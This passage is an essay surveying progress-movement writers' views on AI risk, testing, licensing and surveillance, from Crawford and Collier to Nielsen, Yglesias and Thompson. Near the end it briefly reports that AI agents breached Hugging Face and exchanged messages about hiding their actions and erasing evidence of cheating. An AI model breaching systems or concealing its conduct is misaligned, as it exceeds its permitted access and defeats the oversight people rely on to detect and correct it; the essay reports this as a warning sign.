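James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, has attacked the economics of such scenarios. Even if the technical argument for superintelligence holds up, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in July, the economic argument "isn't great". He half-seriously proposed borrowing a rule that juries may apply to lying witnesses, so that one absurd part of a scenario would discredit the rest. The rule suits forecasters less well, because a witness who lies once may well be dishonest throughout, but someone who gets wages and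 profits wrong can still be right about computer security.

### Crawford's plea to his own side

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), Jason Crawford addresses readers who love technology and feel angry when they hear about AI doom. He asks them to consider what they would think of AI risk if nobody were fighting over it, and expects them to see that AI obviously carries risks. They would not even have to believe that an AI could develop goals of its own, because an ordinary bug could cause a disaster if software ran aircraft, power plants and financial markets.

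He also had a political reason. Crawford thought the public was already worried, so if technologists offered no plan that let development continue, governments would adopt one that stopped it. He feared that an agency demanding proof of safety before approving anything might do to AI what he thinks regulators did to nuclear power. He preferred the American government's approach to self-driving cars, which has let companies introduce them cautiously and step by step.

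Crawford understood why his readers were suspicious. He told them about a commentator in 1820s Britain who, before any passenger locomotive was running, hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. He argued for improving how society handles safety rather than treating safety as the enemy. Cars are a good model for ordinary bugs, because a faulty car endangers one street and the company can take the others off the road, but they are a poor model for an AI that people can no longer switch off.

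### Crawford and Collier

A year later Crawford set out his policies in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (June 2024), an exchange with Clara Collier, the editor in chief of the magazine Asterisk, who argued for effective altruism. The two agree on more than the title suggests.

Crawford wanted companies to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. He approved of "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. He also wanted society to harden itself against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI caused them. He opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, and any licences for chips, computing clusters or training runs. He also opposed a worldwide system for tracking chips to enforce those licences,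 which he called draconian.

He compared METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters Laboratories. The comparison fits the engineering. But a toaster without the laboratory's label lost sales, and fire insurers had paid for the testing because they covered the losses from fires. An AI company that ignores a tester's warning faces few consequences unless its customers, its insurers or the law impose them.

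They disagreed most sharply about probabilities. Crawford said that people in the progress movement often refuse to estimate p(doom) because they think there are too many unknowns for any number to mean much, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Collier also had complaints about the number, since one person may be talking about extinction while another is imagining humans living in a pleasant nature reserve run by machines. But she thought that calling the risk unknowable was a very strong claim. Most arguments about AI risk start from existing technology and look ahead a few years or decades, and she thought people could predict at least something over that period.

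Crawford's own policies suggest she was right. Someone who would accept licences at a 30 per cent risk but reject them at one in a million has to estimate the risk, at least roughly, before opposing them. Crawford gave no estimate in the exchange and did not say what evidence would persuade him to accept licensing.

He was more open to steering technology than his opponents often assume. He agreed that people can and should influence which technologies come first, but said he heard differential technological development praised in the abstract far more often than analyzed for particular fields. Without that analysis, he thought, the idea soon turns into a demand to pause. Collier replied by citing Kevin Esvelt's projects, such as security for DNA synthesis machines and monitoring wastewater for viruses, which involve very little regulation. She also conceded that her side might repeat the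 error of the antinuclear movement, whose reasonable fear of weapons helped produce bad policy on nuclear power.

Collier once told friends that the progress movement might pay for a study of germicidal lamps, because the economy loses so much working time to colds and flu. Her friends cared about the lamps as a defence against engineered pandemics. About two days later, Crawford made the economic case for the lamps on Twitter. The two groups can want the same protection for different reasons, which is probably why so few people oppose broad defences.

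According to Crawford, effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, so that even their best efforts could only slow it slightly and gain a decade or two to prepare. He thinks it is fragile, because most inventive periods in history were short and died out. This helps explain why he fears heavy regulation so much. His view fits nuclear power and housing well, but it is hard to describe AI as fragile in 2026, when the people building it are signing letters about how fast it is moving.

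### Crawford in 2025 and 2026

Crawford's book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2025), again presents AI as both a risk and a way to expand human agency. Its chapter on solutionism lists "rogue AI" among the unavoidable costs and risks of progress, beside pollution and accidents. In a later chapter, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he asks what people will do in the age of AI and answers "Anything we want." He finished the series of chapters in December 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version.

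Crawford (2026) reported in *The Roots of Progress* that by March 2026 he had spent six weeks writing software with Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code. His projects included a to-do list and a game to teach his young daughter two-digit addition. He wrote that it was now impossible not to see that AI would change the world. The agents reminded him of very bright graduates with no professional habits. One talked him out of writing a plan first, the program became buggy, and he discovered that the agent had not been writing automated tests. He taught his agents better practices, and they improved.

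This is his theory of safety on a small scale. Something failed, he found the cause, and he made a rule. That worked because he lost only an afternoon or so. An agent's mistakes with a to-do list do little harm, but companies are giving the same kind of agent far more important work.

Crawford's newsletter of 20 February 2026 had a section on AI safety, and two nearby items suggest what concerned him. One was about improving security and institutions now. The other was headed "The water might boil before we can get the thermometer in", which describes a risk of relying on testing. If models improve faster than people can design tests for them, his preferred safeguards will be out of date when companies apply them.

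### Nielsen's change of mind

Few people have better credentials in both progress studies and AI than Michael Nielsen. His article with Patrick Collison helped lead to the founding of progress studies, and his book on neural networks helped bring two important figures, Chris Olah and Greg Brockman, into AI. He attended the 2015 meeting where OpenAI began. He then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement in OpenAI, although he was sharing a house with Alec Radford in 2018 when Radford invented GPT-2.

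In his 2024 essay, Nielsen describes a personal crisis. Science was central to who he was, and he had begun to suspect it might be leading to catastrophe. He thought about changing careers, becoming an activist against AI and taking his book offline. He decided these would be reflex reactions and that he should understand the problem first.

His reasons are compatible with much of the robustness view. He thinks humanity has coped surprisingly well with the problems technology creates, and says he would probably leave the worry to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. In 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that it would arrive in one to three decades. His main fear is still that it will uncover dangers faster than institutions can respond, whether or not it obeys its owner, so he cares more about how much power it confers than about who holds that power.

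Nielsen also has an explanation for why nobody has given Cowen the convincing case he asked for:

- If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, then finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so it seems to say little about superintelligence.
- A really persuasive argument would lead people to prevent the disaster.
- People who think of a plausible method are, sensibly, reluctant to publish it.

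All three are reasonable, but together they would also make a mistaken fear impossible to refute. Nielsen accepts that asking for more than intuition is fair. When physicists warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they told him which materials would split and why.

In the 2026 talk, Nielsen proposes increasing what he calls the supply of safety. The safety loop that improved aviation works badly when harm comes late or falls on others, and he expects many of AI's harms to be like that. So he wants people to work on the world outside the AI as well as on the AI itself. He says that work on the outside world has always been slower and more expensive, and that the market has rewarded it less.

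Much of this work would involve watching for danger. Nielsen notes that surveillance plays a large part in fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but that it gives the watchers power over everyone else. He is looking for systems whose design limits that power, so that nobody has to trust the authorities. A laboratory that makes DNA to order could use encryption that lets a computer check each order against a list of dangerous sequences without decrypting it. Inspectors could use a similar mathematical method to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. Bostrom's surveillance system would rely on officials to behave well, and Nielsen hopes that mathematical safeguards could reduce that reliance.

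Nielsen admits that nobody is close to a convincing programme. He wants the ideas ready because AI may cause serious disasters in the next decade or two, after which he expects governments to consider measures that now look unrealistic. So even he is relying partly on learning from mistakes, which works only if the first ones are small enough to survive.

Nielsen is unsure, and he has heroes who made opposite choices. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, and later helped lead the conferences that prepared the way for nuclear treaties. John Wheeler stayed, and regretted only that the bomb had come too late to save his brother, who died in Italy in 1944. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right but is not certain, and he still wonders whether working on superintelligence might be the only way to help it go well.

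### Yglesias and Thompson in September 2026

Yglesias and Derek Thompson belong to the "abundance" camp, which wants governments to make it much easier to build homes, power lines and other useful things. Thompson co-wrote the 2025 book that popularized the name. Crawford counts the camp as a wing of the progress movement, though its members are more comfortable with government than he is.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had joined from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but he wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. By one count, the post got more than 100 million views within a day. The public was more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face that summer.

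In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people build something they think might destroy the world. In July more than a thousand people, including Anthropic's chief executive and senior scientists at OpenAI, had signed a letter warning that AI might soon develop too fast for anyone to understand or control. Most of them then went back to working on AI. Thompson imagined a future species reading such letters the way researchers read an AI's written reasoning, and concluding that humans were "delusional, misaligned" and sure they had no choice.

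The danger he describes is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models trains a better one with no person involved. This would remove the pause between generations, when people now find out what has gone wrong.

Yglesias had followed AI risk since 2021 and at first thought little of Coxon's resignation. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026), he explains that he had overlooked how most people judge warnings from AI companies. They assume that anyone who believed AI might kill everyone would not build it, so they dismiss the warnings as marketing or as a bid for favourable rules. Coxon resigned, as they would expect of someone who meant it. Many of his colleagues agree with him but have stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and wrote that "Jacob is correct".

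Yglesias wants to prevent what he calls a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement. He asks sceptics to argue about the danger itself instead of pointing out that the people who first worried about it are eccentric. Founders of successful companies tend to be eccentric too, and the worriers saw the technology coming long before most people did.

That foresight is good evidence about how powerful AI will be, but weaker evidence about whether it will be fatal. People who feared AI were also more likely to apply to a company that promised to make it safe, so opinion inside Anthropic probably overstates how worried a random group of experts would be. But Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing.

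### Other voices in the movement

The progress movement has no shared position on AI. Crawford describes a movement of libertarians, supply-side progressives and "American dynamism" conservatives who all want more science, technology and growth. Among its writers, Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, while Toner, who shares the movement's dislike of central control, takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously.

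Alarm about AI has appeared on Cowen's blog. On 19 September 2026 his co-author Alex Tabarrok (not the Maxwell Tabarrok who criticized Bostrom) published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, which quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for late 2026, and then typed a scream more than a hundred letters long. He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. The quotation does not show that Tabarrok shares this alarm, though he evidently thought his readers should hear it.

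These writers have an audience, and firm opinions attract readers, so ordinary members of the movement may well be less certain than Cowen or Nielsen.

### Whether there will be time to learn

Nearly all of these writers accept that technology has made life safer. They disagree mainly about whether people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. They don't divide neatly over how powerful they expect AI to be, since Cowen, Crawford and Nielsen all expect it to transform the world.

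Cowen and Pinker are both fairly confident, but new evidence should affect them differently. Pinker's confidence depends partly on limits to what AI can do, so it should weaken each time a model passes a limit he expected to hold. Cowen already expects AI to be powerful, so a better benchmark score should hardly change his view, but a serious accident that people failed to contain probably should.

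Crawford hopes that testing can partly replace the time people had to make electricity safe. His position depends on whether tests reveal dangerous behaviour before release, and there is already some reason to doubt that they will. Thompson reports that the agents in the summer's breach exchanged messages about how to hide their actions and erase evidence that they might have cheated. People found and could read those messages, which is the kind of warning Crawford's approach needs. Nielsen fears that the warnings will keep coming, and that people will take a little longer to understand each one.
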